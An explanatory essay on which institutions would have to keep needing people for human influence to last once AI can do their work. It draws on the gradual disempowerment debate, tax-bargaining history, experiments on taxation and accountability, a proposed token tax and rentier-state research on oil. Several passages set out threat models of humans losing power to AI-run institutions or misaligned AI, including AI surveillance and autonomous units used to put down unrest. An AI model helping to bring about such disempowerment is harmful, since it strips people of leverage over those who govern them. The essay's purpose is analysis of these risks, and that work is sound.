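# Which Institutions Would Have to Keep Needing People for Human Influence to Last

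## How being needed gives people power

Governments and employers depend on large numbers of people. States raise most of their money by taxing what people earn and spend, armies recruit soldiers, companies hire workers, ministries rely on officials, and elected politicians need votes. This gives rulers and owners a reason to keep people cooperating, so they have often had to take account of people they cared little about. Economists and political scientists have long studied this connection, mostly to explain why some countries became democracies and others did not. If artificial intelligence (AI) comes to do most of the work that rulers and owners have needed people to do, people might keep all their legal rights and still lose much of their influence. How much they lose would depend on which institutions still needed them, and for what.

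Dependence here means a ruler's or owner's need for many people's cooperation to get something done. It gives those people leverage, the influence that comes from the harm they could do to those in power by no longer cooperating. A substitute is anything that replaces their cooperation, such as oil revenue, foreign soldiers or AI.

### Kinds of power and kinds of dependence

A small shareholder has formal power because the law and the company's rules grant a vote at the annual meeting. The only cook on shift in a full restaurant has no vote, but the owner will probably listen to the cook's complaint about pay. The cook has de facto power, which comes from what a person can do or refuse to do, regardless of the rules.

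*Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2005) traces de facto power, the power a group has without political institutions granting it, to two sources. One is the group's ability to act together even though each member would prefer to let the others take the risks. Medieval peasants, for example, had no constitutional power but sometimes managed to revolt. The other is money, which buys armed force and helps a group use or bend the existing rules. Acemoglu and colleagues concentrate on money because they know of no satisfactory theory of when groups manage to act together. The lack of such a theory matters for any forecast about AI, since ordinary people have usually been numerous but seldom wealthy.

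Formal and de facto power influence each other. As English landowners and merchants grew richer in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, they gained de facto power and used it to put legal limits on the crown. Conversely, in Acemoglu and Robinson's model in *Persistence of Power Elites and Institutions*, a change to democracy gives workers formal power. The landowning elite can respond by investing more in de facto power, for instance through lobbying, so a vote can lose much of its value without any change in the law.

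Dependence divides in a similar way, into practical and legal. Practical dependence exists because no adequate substitute is available. A family with a burst pipe depends on a plumber because nobody in the house can mend it. Legal dependence exists only because a rule requires a human to take part. A family selling a house in Germany depends on a notary because the law requires one to record the sale, even if buyer and seller could write the contract themselves. A good enough machine ends practical dependence, whatever the law says, while legal dependence lasts as long as somebody with authority keeps and enforces the rule. Many jobs rest on both. If machines learned to operate on patients unaided, only licensing law would still oblige a hospital to employ surgeons, and the hospital would have a financial reason to lobby to change it.

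### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of what AI might do to these dependences. It warns that humans could lose influence over economies, states and cultures as AI replaces human participation, even without a sudden takeover or a plot by the machines.

The argument begins with the claim that these large systems serve people fairly well at present, though nothing guarantees it. People steer the systems explicitly, by voting, choosing what to buy, striking or boycotting, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. A shopper can reliably buy coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas find it worth their while to supply it. The shopper has money to spend mainly because they also do work that somebody values. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about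 70 per cent of national income, and pay for work has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. People make up most of both supply and demand, so the economy caters to them without anyone having had to plan it.

People also have power over a government that needs them. A government funded by taxes on wages needs a productive population. It needs soldiers and police, so it has to avoid enraging the part of society from which it recruits them, and individual officers can refuse an order. It needs officials, who use their own judgement when they apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections, and that people underrate it because they have never lived without it.

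AI removes the implicit support by doing the work itself. It also weakens the explicit support. A strike has little force against a company that can run without its staff, and consumers without wages have less to spend. Kulveit and colleagues add that markets and states already reward some things that are bad for people, and that AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do. Losses in one domain then spread to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for example, can spend some of that profit to shape regulation and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier.

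*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would go along with this because of competition. A firm that insists on human decisions loses business to one that does not, and a state that keeps humans in its army or ministries fears falling behind its rivals. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and co-author of the paper, gave the example of surgery in a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covers risks from AI. He said that once machines operate better than surgeons, putting a human in charge of an operation will look irresponsible, even to people who would like humans to keep their jobs.

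Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two end points. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably, perhaps on dividends or state payments, while their share of influence shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic needs, because AI-run activity outbids them for land and energy or because nobody maintains the supply chains they depend on. Kulveit and colleagues argue that state payments would not fully solve the problem. Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would address the economic part, but it would make people rely on the state just when it no longer needed them.

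This is a chain of reasoning backed by historical analogies, with no measurement of how much of people's present influence comes from either support. The link between need and good treatment calls for the most care. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours. Being needed can limit how badly rulers treat people, but that limit can still allow very bad treatment. Slave owners needed slaves, and the rulers of North Korea need farmers, soldiers and officials as much as other governments do, though Duvenaud himself cites the country as one where people have almost no say. Something besides need must explain why some people who do necessary work have influence and others have none.

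### When need turns into influence

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) explains much of how being needed gives people power, using a small game between a government and a citizen. The government has taken something worth 1 from the citizen, for example by raising a tax. The citizen can put up with it, protest at some loss to themselves, or withdraw, which includes emigrating, moving savings, working less or voting for somebody else. The government values the citizen's continued cooperation at L.

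Working backwards from the last move, Clark and colleagues find that the government gives way only if two conditions hold. L must be greater than 1, meaning that the government needs the citizen's cooperation more than it wants what it took. The citizen must also be better off withdrawing than putting up with the loss, or the threat to withdraw is not credible. In North Korea, the government needs its citizens but they have no way out, so it does not have to give way. A citizen who can leave but isn't needed has no power over the government either, because it is content to see them go. A cheap substitute for the citizen's work lowers L, and once L is below 1 the government ignores protest however good the citizen's alternatives are.

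East Germany is Clark and colleagues' main historical case. The government built the Berlin Wall in 1961 because it was losing people its economy needed, and for most of the next three decades its citizens appeared loyal. In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria. East Germans could leave again, crowds filled the streets of Leipzig and East Berlin, and within months the ruling party opened the Wall. Clark and colleagues conclude that the regime had depended on its people throughout and could ignore them only while they couldn't leave. Other things had also changed, above all that Moscow was no longer willing to send troops, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the argument than as proof.

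When Clark and colleagues let the government move first, a government that needs certain citizens, and knows that they could withdraw, never takes the benefit away from them, so they get what they want without protesting. Researchers who look for power by counting protests or lobbying campaigns will therefore miss the groups that have most of it. A loss of power would also be hard to detect. If leverage works mainly through concessions that rulers make in advance, then when a group loses it, rulers would stop making those concessions, which is hard to tell apart from an ordinary change of policy.

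### An illustration with numbers

A simple model shows how a substitute changes the bargain. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose that a ruler relies on a large group for some service and that the group might withdraw it. The ruler could then bear the loss, at a cost D, replace the group, at a cost R, or force it back to work, at a cost C. A ruler who cares only about cost takes the cheapest course, so a withdrawal costs min(D, R, C), meaning the smallest of the three amounts. If the chance of a large withdrawal is q, the most the ruler will concede in advance to avoid one is

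q × min(D, R, C).

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a group will walk out. The ruler could endure the walkout at a cost of 60, replace the members for 200, or force them back to work for 50. Force is the cheapest response, so the ruler will concede up to 0.3 × 50 = 15 to avoid a walkout. If AI cuts the cost of replacement to 5, that limit falls to 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. The members work as well as before and are just as ready to walk out, but they have lost nine-tenths of their leverage.

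| Situation | D | R | C | q | Largest concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement very expensive | 60 | 200 | 50 | 0.3 | 15 |
| Replacement costs as much as force | 60 | 50 | 50 | 0.3 | 15 |
| Replacement cheap | 60 | 5 | 50 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Replacement expensive, force cheaper, organising harder | 60 | 200 | 20 | 0.1 | 2 |

Between the first two rows of the table, replacement becomes 75 per cent cheaper but the concession stays the same, because force is still the cheaper option. Leverage starts to fall only when replacement costs less than force, and from then on it falls in proportion to the cost of replacement. A country could therefore automate for years with no visible political effect and then see a rapid one. A credible ability to replace people is enough to lower the ceiling from 15 to 1.5, so the ruler has a reason to pay for the substitute even if it is never used.

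In the last row, nobody has found a substitute for the group's work, but easier coercion and a smaller chance of joint action weaken the group nearly as much as a substitute would. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how this might happen, with AI surveillance that detects unrest early and autonomous units that put it down. The cost of force, C, also depends on people. Forcing a large group back to work normally takes soldiers and police, and C is high partly because they might refuse. If machines took over that job, C would fall for every other group at once.

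The model leaves out a good deal. It assumes that a concession removes the whole risk of withdrawal, that the ruler knows the costs, and that a ruler never concedes anything out of conviction or habit. It is still enough to yield four tests for any particular dependence, whether on taxpayers, soldiers or voters:

- Is the contribution hard to replace? If a substitute is cheap, R is low and little else about the contribution matters.
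- Is it spread over many people? A state that needs two hundred engineers to run its computers depends on two hundred engineers, and the leverage is theirs and not the population's.
- Can those people withdraw it together? One taxpayer who refuses to pay goes to court, while a million who refuse are a political crisis. This test is about q.
- Is it hard to extract by force? Guards can make prisoners dig, but they will find it much harder to make them design an engine. This test is about C.

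All four assume that a withdrawal would do harm. Rose Hadshar, who studies concentration of power at the research organisation Forethought, told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that labour is valuable and that nobody can seize it from its owner, although the owner can be locked up. Today anyone who wants to run Amazon, invade a country or stage a coup needs a great many willing people, and Hadshar expects that need to disappear if AI can do all economically valuable work. Labour would still be impossible to seize, but withholding it would no longer hurt anyone.

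### Who would hold the power instead

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Hadshar's, accepts much of this but disagrees about the outcome. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he agrees that states lose a reason to look after citizens whose labour has no economic value, which some writers call the "intelligence curse". But he argues that this would probably concentrate power among a few humans, and that all humans would lose power only if AI were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims other than those its developers and users intended.

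The economic half of the objection is that wages may vanish, but people will still own the companies, the land and the computers, and AI can invest on their behalf. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. The political half is that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would see their own loss of control approaching, because they would have truthful and highly capable AI advisers. Davidson cannot see why so small a group would fail to agree to stop it, and guesses that a future in which every human loses power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This figure comes from notes that Davidson labelled very rough and is not based on a calculation.

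Kulveit replied in the comments that formal power does not always continue to give real power. British officials do many things in the King's name. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs descends from bodies that collected duties for medieval kings, who had a large say in those duties and could spend the proceeds. The present King can do neither. AI systems that serve a ministry or a company might similarly come to serve the institution itself, while the humans at the top sign what it produces. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power gradually and quietly, since Charles I was beheaded and James II was deposed. The history supports Davidson here, because the people who took power from the kings had leverage of their own. If only a few humans have any leverage, it is less clear who would take power from them.

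One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested a different route, in which leaders are short-sighted. A leader might accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards, and rivals who refused such bargains would fall behind those who accepted them. This is possible, but it would require many powerful people to choose badly despite good advice. If AI is well aligned, concentration of power seems more likely.

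Whether a few humans rule or institutions run without any human effectively in charge, nobody in power needs the cooperation of a nurse or a bus driver. But a remedy that works against one outcome may fail against the other. A few human rulers might be generous, and their rivals or a court might restrain them. If no human is effectively in charge, a law that requires a human official may secure only a signature, and even a well-meaning president could not give people their influence back. One outcome may also lead to the other. Duvenaud expects people's hold on the state to weaken slowly first, which would make a coup easier.

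Davidson takes some comfort in the slowness of the process, which should give people time to understand the problem and respond as it appears. But people need leverage to respond, and they will have less of it if they wait until their influence has visibly fallen. In the numerical illustration, the largest concession stays at 15 and falls only once replacement becomes cheaper than force.

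## Taxation and the bargain for consent

A government that lives on taxes needs people to earn money, declare it and pay part of it in tax. It can use force, but force is expensive and works badly on people who can hide what they own. A ruler who gives taxpayers some say over how much they pay and how it is spent may collect more than one who relies on force alone. Political scientists call this exchange tax bargaining, and many accounts of how representative government began depend on it.

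### Why a ruler would consult taxpayers

Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien argued in a 1985 paper that governments seeking revenue "may defer to the citizens' policy preferences" (quoted in de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, *On Revenues and Accountability*, 2018). Citizens gain more from such bargains if they can easily move their assets.

A taxpayer's influence depends on how much revenue they can withhold, which may be very different from how much they pay. Suppose a king taxes property at 20 per cent, and a landowner and a merchant each have property worth 100. Both are equally opposed to a war the king is planning. If the war goes ahead, the landowner can hide 10 and the merchant can ship 80 abroad. The king would lose 2 in tax from the landowner and 16 from the merchant, so the merchant's objection carries eight times the weight, although both pay the same tax.

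Most people have little they can ship abroad. Margaret Levi's *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) explains how they might still have leverage as a group. Levi, a political scientist, describes much tax payment as quasi-voluntary compliance: people choose to pay, although the state punishes those it catches not paying. They keep paying as long as they believe that others are paying too and that the state is keeping its side of the bargain. This saves the state a great deal of money, because a few inspectors can deal with the rest when nearly everyone pays. If half the population stopped, no realistic number of inspectors would be enough. An assembly that approves taxes and examines the accounts helps maintain both beliefs.

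Modern tax systems have weakened this kind of leverage. In most rich countries employers deduct income tax before they pay wages, and shops include sales taxes in their prices. An employee angry with the government can work less, work off the books, emigrate or vote against it, but usually has no tax payment to hold back.

### War, Parliament and the tsar

Charles Tilly, a historical sociologist, argued that war made European rulers need taxpayers. As armies became more expensive, rulers could no longer pay for them from their own land, the sale of offices and the minting of coins, so they had to tax more widely. Tilly thought that rulers had to negotiate with merchants and lenders where trade was plentiful, but relied more on coercion where most wealth was in land and grain.

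England is the usual example of negotiation. Charles I ruled without Parliament from 1629 to 1640 and raised money in ways that did not need its approval. One was ship money, a levy that coastal areas traditionally paid in wartime, which he extended to the whole country in 1635. Most people paid at first, but by 1640 most were refusing, much as Levi's account would predict. The king needed money for a war with Scotland, so he had to recall Parliament, which outlawed ship money and barred him from dissolving it without its consent. After a civil war and a second revolution, the Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal for the crown to raise money without Parliament's approval. Parliament has met every year since, and taxes rose far above what Charles had collected.

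This bargain included few people, because members of Parliament mostly represented property owners. In the eighteenth century, duties on beer, salt and other everyday goods became the largest source of revenue. Most of the people who paid these duties had no vote, and in practice they could avoid the duty on beer only by drinking less of it.

Russia taxed heavily and gave its taxpayers no representation. A law code of 1649 had tied peasants to their landlords' estates. To pay for his army, Peter the Great introduced a poll tax on every male peasant and townsman, infants included, and began collecting it in 1724. He stationed regiments in the districts that paid for them and made the soldiers help collect the tax. Landlords answered for their serfs' payments and kept their power over them, so the tsar had a kind of bargain with the nobility, though not with the taxpayers. Russia had no elected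 national parliament until 1906.

Both rulers badly needed money for war. English merchants and gentry could withhold it, while Russian serfs could neither leave nor hide. The two countries differed in many other ways, and England had a parliament long before Charles I, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of taxation. Some historians also reject the idea of a bargain between ruler and taxpayers. Deborah Boucoyannis, for example, stresses how much coercion taxation has always involved.

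### What people do when the state taxes them

Experiments can isolate at least the first step, in which being asked for tax leads people to make demands of their own. Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, studied a campaign in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the provincial government first tried to collect property tax from ordinary residents in 2016. It chose at random which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods the collectors would visit. They went door to door, wrote a tax number on the wall of each house and asked for payment on the spot. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were still supposed to pay at the tax ministry, and almost nobody did.

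The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1 per cent to 11.6 per cent. Weigel then counted who came to town hall meetings with officials or put an evaluation of the government in a drop box in the city centre. The campaign raised participation by about 5 percentage points, or 31 per cent. People took participation seriously, since it cost the average person about a day's household income in transport and lost time. The effect did not appear to fade over an average of eight months.

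Within the taxed neighbourhoods, people who had paid were no more likely to take part than people who had not. Those whom the collectors had registered but who had not paid were more active, as one would expect from bargaining, since they still had a payment to offer. One resident complained that the government did nothing about erosion, then asked, "So why should we pay?" But some people who had already paid also took part, and they had nothing left to withhold. Weigel thinks the campaign may also have persuaded residents that the government was more capable than they had assumed, and therefore more worth lobbying.

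*Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013) compared taxes with windfalls, meaning money a government receives without collecting it from its citizens. The experiment involved 1,863 people in Blora, an Indonesian district funded mainly by central government transfers, with some oil and gas revenue. One group paid a simulated tax to the district and heard how much of the district's budget came from taxes. The other group paid nothing and heard about the windfalls. The taxed group was about 5 percentage points more willing to monitor the budget and about 6 points more likely to send a postcard expressing dissatisfaction with the district's leader, but it was no more likely to take part in politics overall. When participants learned how the district really spent its money, the windfall group reacted to waste at least as strongly as the taxed group did. A 2022 check listed in FORRT's database of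 replications reproduced seven of eight claims from Paler's own data. This supports the calculations, but nobody has repeated the experiment in the same form elsewhere.

Taxes might also provoke people simply because losing money hurts. Martin (2016), in *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability*, builds a model on this idea. Suppose the government has 20 to spend on a citizen, from either foreign aid or a tax on that citizen, and an official steals half. With aid, the citizen gains 10 instead of 20. With a tax, the citizen pays 20 and gets back only 10, ending up 10 worse off instead of breaking even. If a loss hurts twice as much as an equal gain pleases, the theft lowers the untaxed citizen's satisfaction by 10 units and the taxed citizen's by 20. If the effort of protesting is equivalent to losing 15 units of satisfaction, only the taxed citizen will protest.

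Martin tested the model with games in Uganda in which a player acting as a citizen could pay to punish a leader who kept too much of a shared fund. The fund came either from a tax on the citizen or from outside. IPA, which ran the study, reports in *Taxation and Government Accountability in Uganda* that 371 Kampala residents took part and that the taxed players were 13 per cent more likely to punish. Martin puts the increase at 30 per cent among the groups with the most experience of paying tax in real life. But if loss aversion were the whole explanation, the people who paid in Kananga should have been more active than those who did not.

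De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues found no such effect in a much larger study, of 3,653 Ghanaians and 3,186 Ugandans. Interviewers told each person that the government would soon receive a large sum and randomly attributed it to taxes, oil or foreign aid. A fourth group heard about aid to charities instead. The interviewers then invited people to sign a petition for an independent agency to track the money, to text their member of parliament, and to give part of their interview fee to watchdog groups. About 60 per cent signed and about half donated, whether they were told the money came from taxes, oil or aid. About 500 current and former members of parliament also saw little difference between the sources. The published version, *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes* (2019), reports the same result.

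The studies exposed people to taxes in different ways. In Kananga a collector came to the door, and in Blora and Kampala people handed over money in an exercise. In the Ghana and Uganda study, people heard a few sentences about taxes that everybody would pay at some point, and those told about taxes were the most likely to forget the source by the end of the interview. A tax that people see and feel probably makes them more demanding, while merely knowing that the state runs on taxes may have little effect. As taxes have become less visible, they may have lost some of their political effect.

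People may also make the same demands without being taxed. In *Owning It* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020), people who felt that public money belonged to them were more willing to punish leaders who misused it. Simple prompts to that effect raised demands over oil and aid money to the level that taxes produced. Citizens of a state funded by AI companies might therefore complain as loudly as taxpayers do. But the residents of Kananga had some leverage because the government wanted something from them that they could refuse to give, and these citizens would not have that.

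### What governments do in return

These experiments measure what citizens want and do, but they provide much less evidence on whether governments give way, which the bargaining theory also requires. Martin describes one clear success in the Ugandan town of Lira. In 2012 the town stopped collecting rubbish from its market, where traders paid fees that were an important source of local revenue. The traders dumped the rubbish in front of City Hall and threatened to do the same at councillors' homes, and collection soon resumed. It is hard to know whether the council gave way because it needed the fees or because of the dumping.

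A government can also respond by giving up the tax. All adult men in Uganda had to pay a graduated tax, which involved no bargaining, and people were jailed for not paying it. The tax became a rallying point for the opposition, and the government abolished it in 2006. *Understanding Taxation in Uganda* (Martin, 2023) argues that the growth of democracy led the government to eliminate several important taxes. Local observers believe that Ugandans then became less engaged in politics. In 2012 investigators found that almost 20 million dollars of foreign aid had disappeared from the prime minister's office, and Martin found no press reports of protests about it. A government with another source of money can thus satisfy taxpayers by abolishing a tax, which also frees it from depending on them.

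Martin also cites cross-country comparisons in which governments that rely more on taxes are more democratic and provide more public services. The direction of cause is uncertain, because people pay more willingly when they trust their government. Counting complaints also misses the concessions that governments make before anyone complains, as in Clark and colleagues' model. There is fairly good evidence that taxes make people more demanding, at least when the tax is visible, but the evidence that needing taxes makes governments more obliging is mostly historical.

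### How far AI would shift the tax base

Rich countries still depend heavily on taxing work. In the average member of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, personal income tax and social security contributions each bring in roughly a quarter of tax revenue. Some personal income tax falls on dividends and rents, so taxes on work make up a little under half of the total. Workers also pay much of the tax on consumption when they spend their wages.

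Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, estimate what automation would do to public budgets in the European Union. Taxes there take 37.0 per cent of labour income but only 19.6 per cent of capital income, which includes profits, interest and rents. When a machine replaces a worker, income moves from the heavily taxed category to the lightly taxed one. In their model, the deficit changes as follows, with everything measured as a share of the economy's output:

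change in deficit = (1 + *c*) × change in public services − (*l* − *k*) × change in labour share.

Here *c*, *l* and *k* are the tax rates on consumption, labour and capital. The consumption rate appears because the state taxes private spending, whose share of the economy falls by as much as the share of public services rises.

In the main scenario, machines take over a further 5 per cent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 per cent in public services. Output grows by 12 per cent and the labour share falls by about 4.5 percentage points. Multiplying this fall by the 17.4-point gap between the two tax rates gives a 0.79-point increase in the deficit. A slight rise in the relative price of public services brings the total to 0.87 points. The increase ranges from 0.41 points in Luxembourg to 1.43 in Slovakia, mainly because the gap between the tax rates is much wider in Slovakia.

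These figures assume that public services grow as people demand more of them. If governments held services at their present level while the economy grew, the deficit would fall by 1.54 points. Who owns the new capital matters more. If foreign investors owned all of it and paid tax on it only in their home countries, the deficit would rise by 2.9 points, whatever governments did about services.

The study's figures on deficits also allow a rough estimate of how much governments depend on taxing workers. If each tax rate is multiplied by the income or spending it applies to, labour provides about 43 per cent of what European governments raise from labour, capital and consumption. After the main scenario, it would still provide about 40 per cent. Wages rise by 2.8 per cent, so governments collect more from workers, though less relative to the size of the economy. On these numbers, a moderate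 wave of automation would strain budgets, but governments would still depend on workers for much of their revenue.

Bastani and colleagues present their scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts of how far automation will go. They also assume that everyone who loses a job finds another. Their largest scenario automates only a further 10 per cent of tasks, whereas AI capable of nearly all the work people do could automate far more.

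A simpler calculation shows what happens beyond that range. In an economy with an output of 100, the government might tax labour income at 30 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent. With a labour share of 60 per cent, it collects 18 from labour and 6 from capital, or 24 in all. If the labour share falls to 40 per cent, it collects 12 and 9, or 21 in all, and the proportion of revenue that comes from labour falls from 75 to 57 per cent.

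| Labour share of income | Tax from labour | Tax from capital | Total | Labour's part | Capital tax rate needed to raise 24 | Labour's part at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18 | 6 | 24 | 75% | 15% | 75% |
| 40% | 12 | 9 | 21 | 57% | 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 3 | 13.5 | 16.5 | 18% | 23% | 12.5% |

The loss of revenue is the easier problem. The government in the second row could raise its tax on capital from 15 to 20 per cent, or wait for output to grow by about 14 per cent. Growth would leave labour's share of revenue at 57 per cent, but the higher capital tax would reduce it to 50. A finance minister who responds sensibly to automation therefore makes the state less dependent on its workers.

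### If a few AI companies paid most of the tax

By Bates and Lien's reasoning, leverage would pass to the companies. A handful of them could coordinate far more easily than millions of employees, and they can move profits much as the merchant moved goods. Suppose that five companies each pay 12 per cent of a government's revenue. If one of them moves half its taxable profit abroad, the government loses 6 per cent of its revenue, and the company doesn't have to persuade anyone else to join in.

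Ireland gives some idea of the result. In recent years ten companies have paid more than half of its corporation tax, much of it on the profits of American technology and drug firms. When the European Commission ruled in 2016 that Apple owed Ireland 13 billion euros in back taxes, the Irish government went to court to argue that it was not owed the money, and lost in 2024. Ireland maintained that it had given Apple no special treatment, but it also had to consider its reputation with other investors, the kind of concern that Bates and Lien would expect.

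But a few large taxpayers are also easier to coerce than a whole population. A government can't jail everyone who works off the books, but it can threaten five chief executives or seize a data centre, which can't be moved abroad quickly. The balance of power between governments and companies would probably depend on where the companies keep their people and machines. A government that hosts them could force payment, and power might concentrate in whoever controls that government. A country that only buys AI services from abroad would have much less leverage over the companies. In either case, ordinary taxpayers would not regain the bargaining power they have lost.

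### The token tax

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax meant to be harder for such companies to avoid. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies commonly charge by the number of tokens a model reads and writes. The tax would be a percentage of that charge. At 10 per cent, a company that charged a customer 1 dollar would owe the government 10 cents.

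One argument for it is that taxes on wages will raise less and less. Irwin and colleagues cite a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a labour tax can raise, whatever its rate, as a share of national income: (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)). Here α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to the tax. If ε is 1, the ceiling falls from 37.5 per cent when capital receives 40 per cent of income to about 9 per cent when capital receives 90 per cent.

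AI companies' profits are hard to tax because the companies can assign their main assets, which are intangible, to subsidiaries in low-tax countries. A customer's location is harder to change. Irwin and colleagues would therefore collect the tax where people use the AI, so that even countries without data centres would receive revenue. The cloud companies that run the models would check the number of tokens. If they could not verify it from outside, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the model's internal workings. Rates would vary between types of model, because the number of tokens in the same sentence depends on the model and the language.

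Irwin and colleagues list models that users run on their own computers as an unsolved problem, since there is no sale to tax. They would also tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment, so a company that replaced its accounts department with AI would pay no tax on the tokens it bought. The tax would then do little to remove the advantage that most tax systems give AI over human workers, although removing that advantage is one of their reasons for proposing the tax.

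The token tax has much in its favour as a source of money, especially for countries that import AI, but it would do less for people's leverage. Companies would probably pass some of the cost on to their customers, so ordinary people would still pay tax, but as part of a price, where they are least likely to notice it. They could refuse to pay only by giving up AI services, which would become harder as more of daily life came to depend on them. Irwin and colleagues want governments to adopt the tax early, before they lose their reasons to look after citizens whose work no longer funds the state. The tax would not give governments a new reason, so how they spent the money would depend on whatever other power people still had over them.

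## Oil states and other governments that did not need their citizens' taxes

Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia do not tax their citizens' wages. Their governments pay for schools, hospitals, armies and many public jobs by selling oil and gas abroad. If governments take account of citizens partly because they need their taxes, people in these countries should have less influence than people elsewhere. They do have less influence, but researchers have argued for decades about how much of the difference is due to oil. The answer matters for AI because a state funded by the profits of a few AI companies might come to resemble one funded by oil.

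### The theory of the rentier state

Economists use "rent" for income from controlling something scarce, such as an oil field, that needs little work from the population. In the early twentieth century they used "rentier state" for European countries that lent money abroad. Hossein Mahdavy gave the term its present meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran, applying it to states that receive large payments from foreign people, companies or governments. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point out that Mahdavy wrote mainly about economic development and discussed politics only at the end. He observed that a government with such an income could grow without taxing anyone, which made it independent of its citizens and let it bribe or coerce its opponents more easily.

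Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed this remark into a theory in *The Rentier State*, a book they edited in 1987. Beblawi defined a rentier state as one in which foreigners pay the rent, the government receives it directly, and only a few people help to produce it while the majority spend it or hand it out. Luciani contrasted states that mainly distribute money with states that must raise it from production at home. Scholars summed up the argument as "no representation without taxation", reversing the old slogan.

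Oil fits the definition well because a workforce of tens of thousands, many of whom may be foreigners, can produce most of a government's revenue. Coffee does not fit, because growing it takes many farmers, who are paid before the government can tax them.

### What oil money does for a ruler

A government with oil revenue can leave its people untaxed, and people who pay no taxes can't put pressure on it by withholding them. Kuwait's merchants had this leverage and lost it. Before oil, the ruling family relied on customs duties and on loans from the merchants who owned the pearling fleet. When the ruler raised taxes around 1910, several leading merchants moved to Bahrain, and he withdrew the taxes to get them back. In 1938 merchants pressed a later ruler into accepting an elected assembly, but he closed it within months. Oil exports began in 1946. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) cites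 Jill Crystal's finding that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants.

In Jordan, by contrast, foreign aid and money sent home by Jordanians abroad fell in the 1980s, and Laurie Brand argued that this led to more pressure for political representation. In 1989, after riots over price rises, the country held its first general election in 22 years. But John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist, doubted that taxes had ever led to demands for democracy in the region, though he thought heavy taxes had caused revolts there, especially in the countryside.

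Rulers can also use oil money to keep people content. In early 2011, as protests brought down the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, the Saudi king announced about 130 billion dollars of spending on housing, wages and jobs. Some of it paid for 60,000 new posts in the interior ministry, which runs the police, so the package funded both loyalty and the means of repression. In the 1990s, the government of the Republic of Congo used money from an oil boom to build up the army and train a special presidential guard.

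Oil revenue also weakens groups that might organise against the government. In countries without oil, merchants, trade unions and professional bodies often have money of their own. In an oil state the government is the main customer, employer and lender, so few organisations can offend it without risking their income. Scholars disagree about whether rulers intended this. Kiren Chaudhry argued that Middle Eastern governments deliberately destroyed independent institutions in the 1970s and set up others that suited them. Ruth First, writing about Libya, saw no consistent policy of that kind. She thought the state's own businesses left little room for an independent middle class.

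Ross tested these explanations by adding each one to a statistical model of how democratic each country was. If oil protects rulers by keeping taxes low, its apparent effect should shrink once the model accounts for how much a government relies on taxing people and companies. It shrank by 17 per cent. Adding government consumption reduced the effect by 7 per cent and adding military spending reduced it by 6 per cent, while adding the overall size of government, a rough stand-in for the lack of independent groups, made no difference. Taxation explained more than the other factors but left most of the link between oil and authoritarian rule unexplained. This may be partly because the measures were crude. For example, a large government can exist alongside many independent associations.

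Later evidence on these mechanisms is also patchy, and Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, describes their support in cross-country data as somewhat fragile. One of the better studies, which used surveys from fifteen African countries, found that as income from natural resources rose, people thought the government was enforcing taxes less strictly, and they demanded less democracy. Ross also describes a different explanation, in which oil gives rulers a stronger motive to stay in power as well as more money. Control of the government is worth more when it brings control of an oil field, so a ruler will spend more to keep it.

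### Does oil really keep countries undemocratic?

Ross's 2001 study, which began the statistical debate, covered 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and scored democracy from 0 to 10. Ross compared countries' scores with their oil exports five years earlier, measured as a share of the economy, and controlled for income, religion, OECD membership and previous political system. A country that relied on oil as heavily as Kuwait, Nigeria or Angola did in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points over five years because of it. Exporters of food and other farm products showed no such loss, which is consistent with Beblawi's definition. The effect was much larger in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, a new oil field producing 10 billion dollars a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if the average income was 800 dollars, but by only 0.16 if it was 8,000.

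Oil states differ from other countries in many ways besides oil, which weakens such comparisons. Saudi Arabia, for example, was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there. Researchers often address this problem with fixed effects, a method that essentially compares each country with itself at different times to remove the influence of lasting features such as geography or colonial history. Ross reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant with this method.

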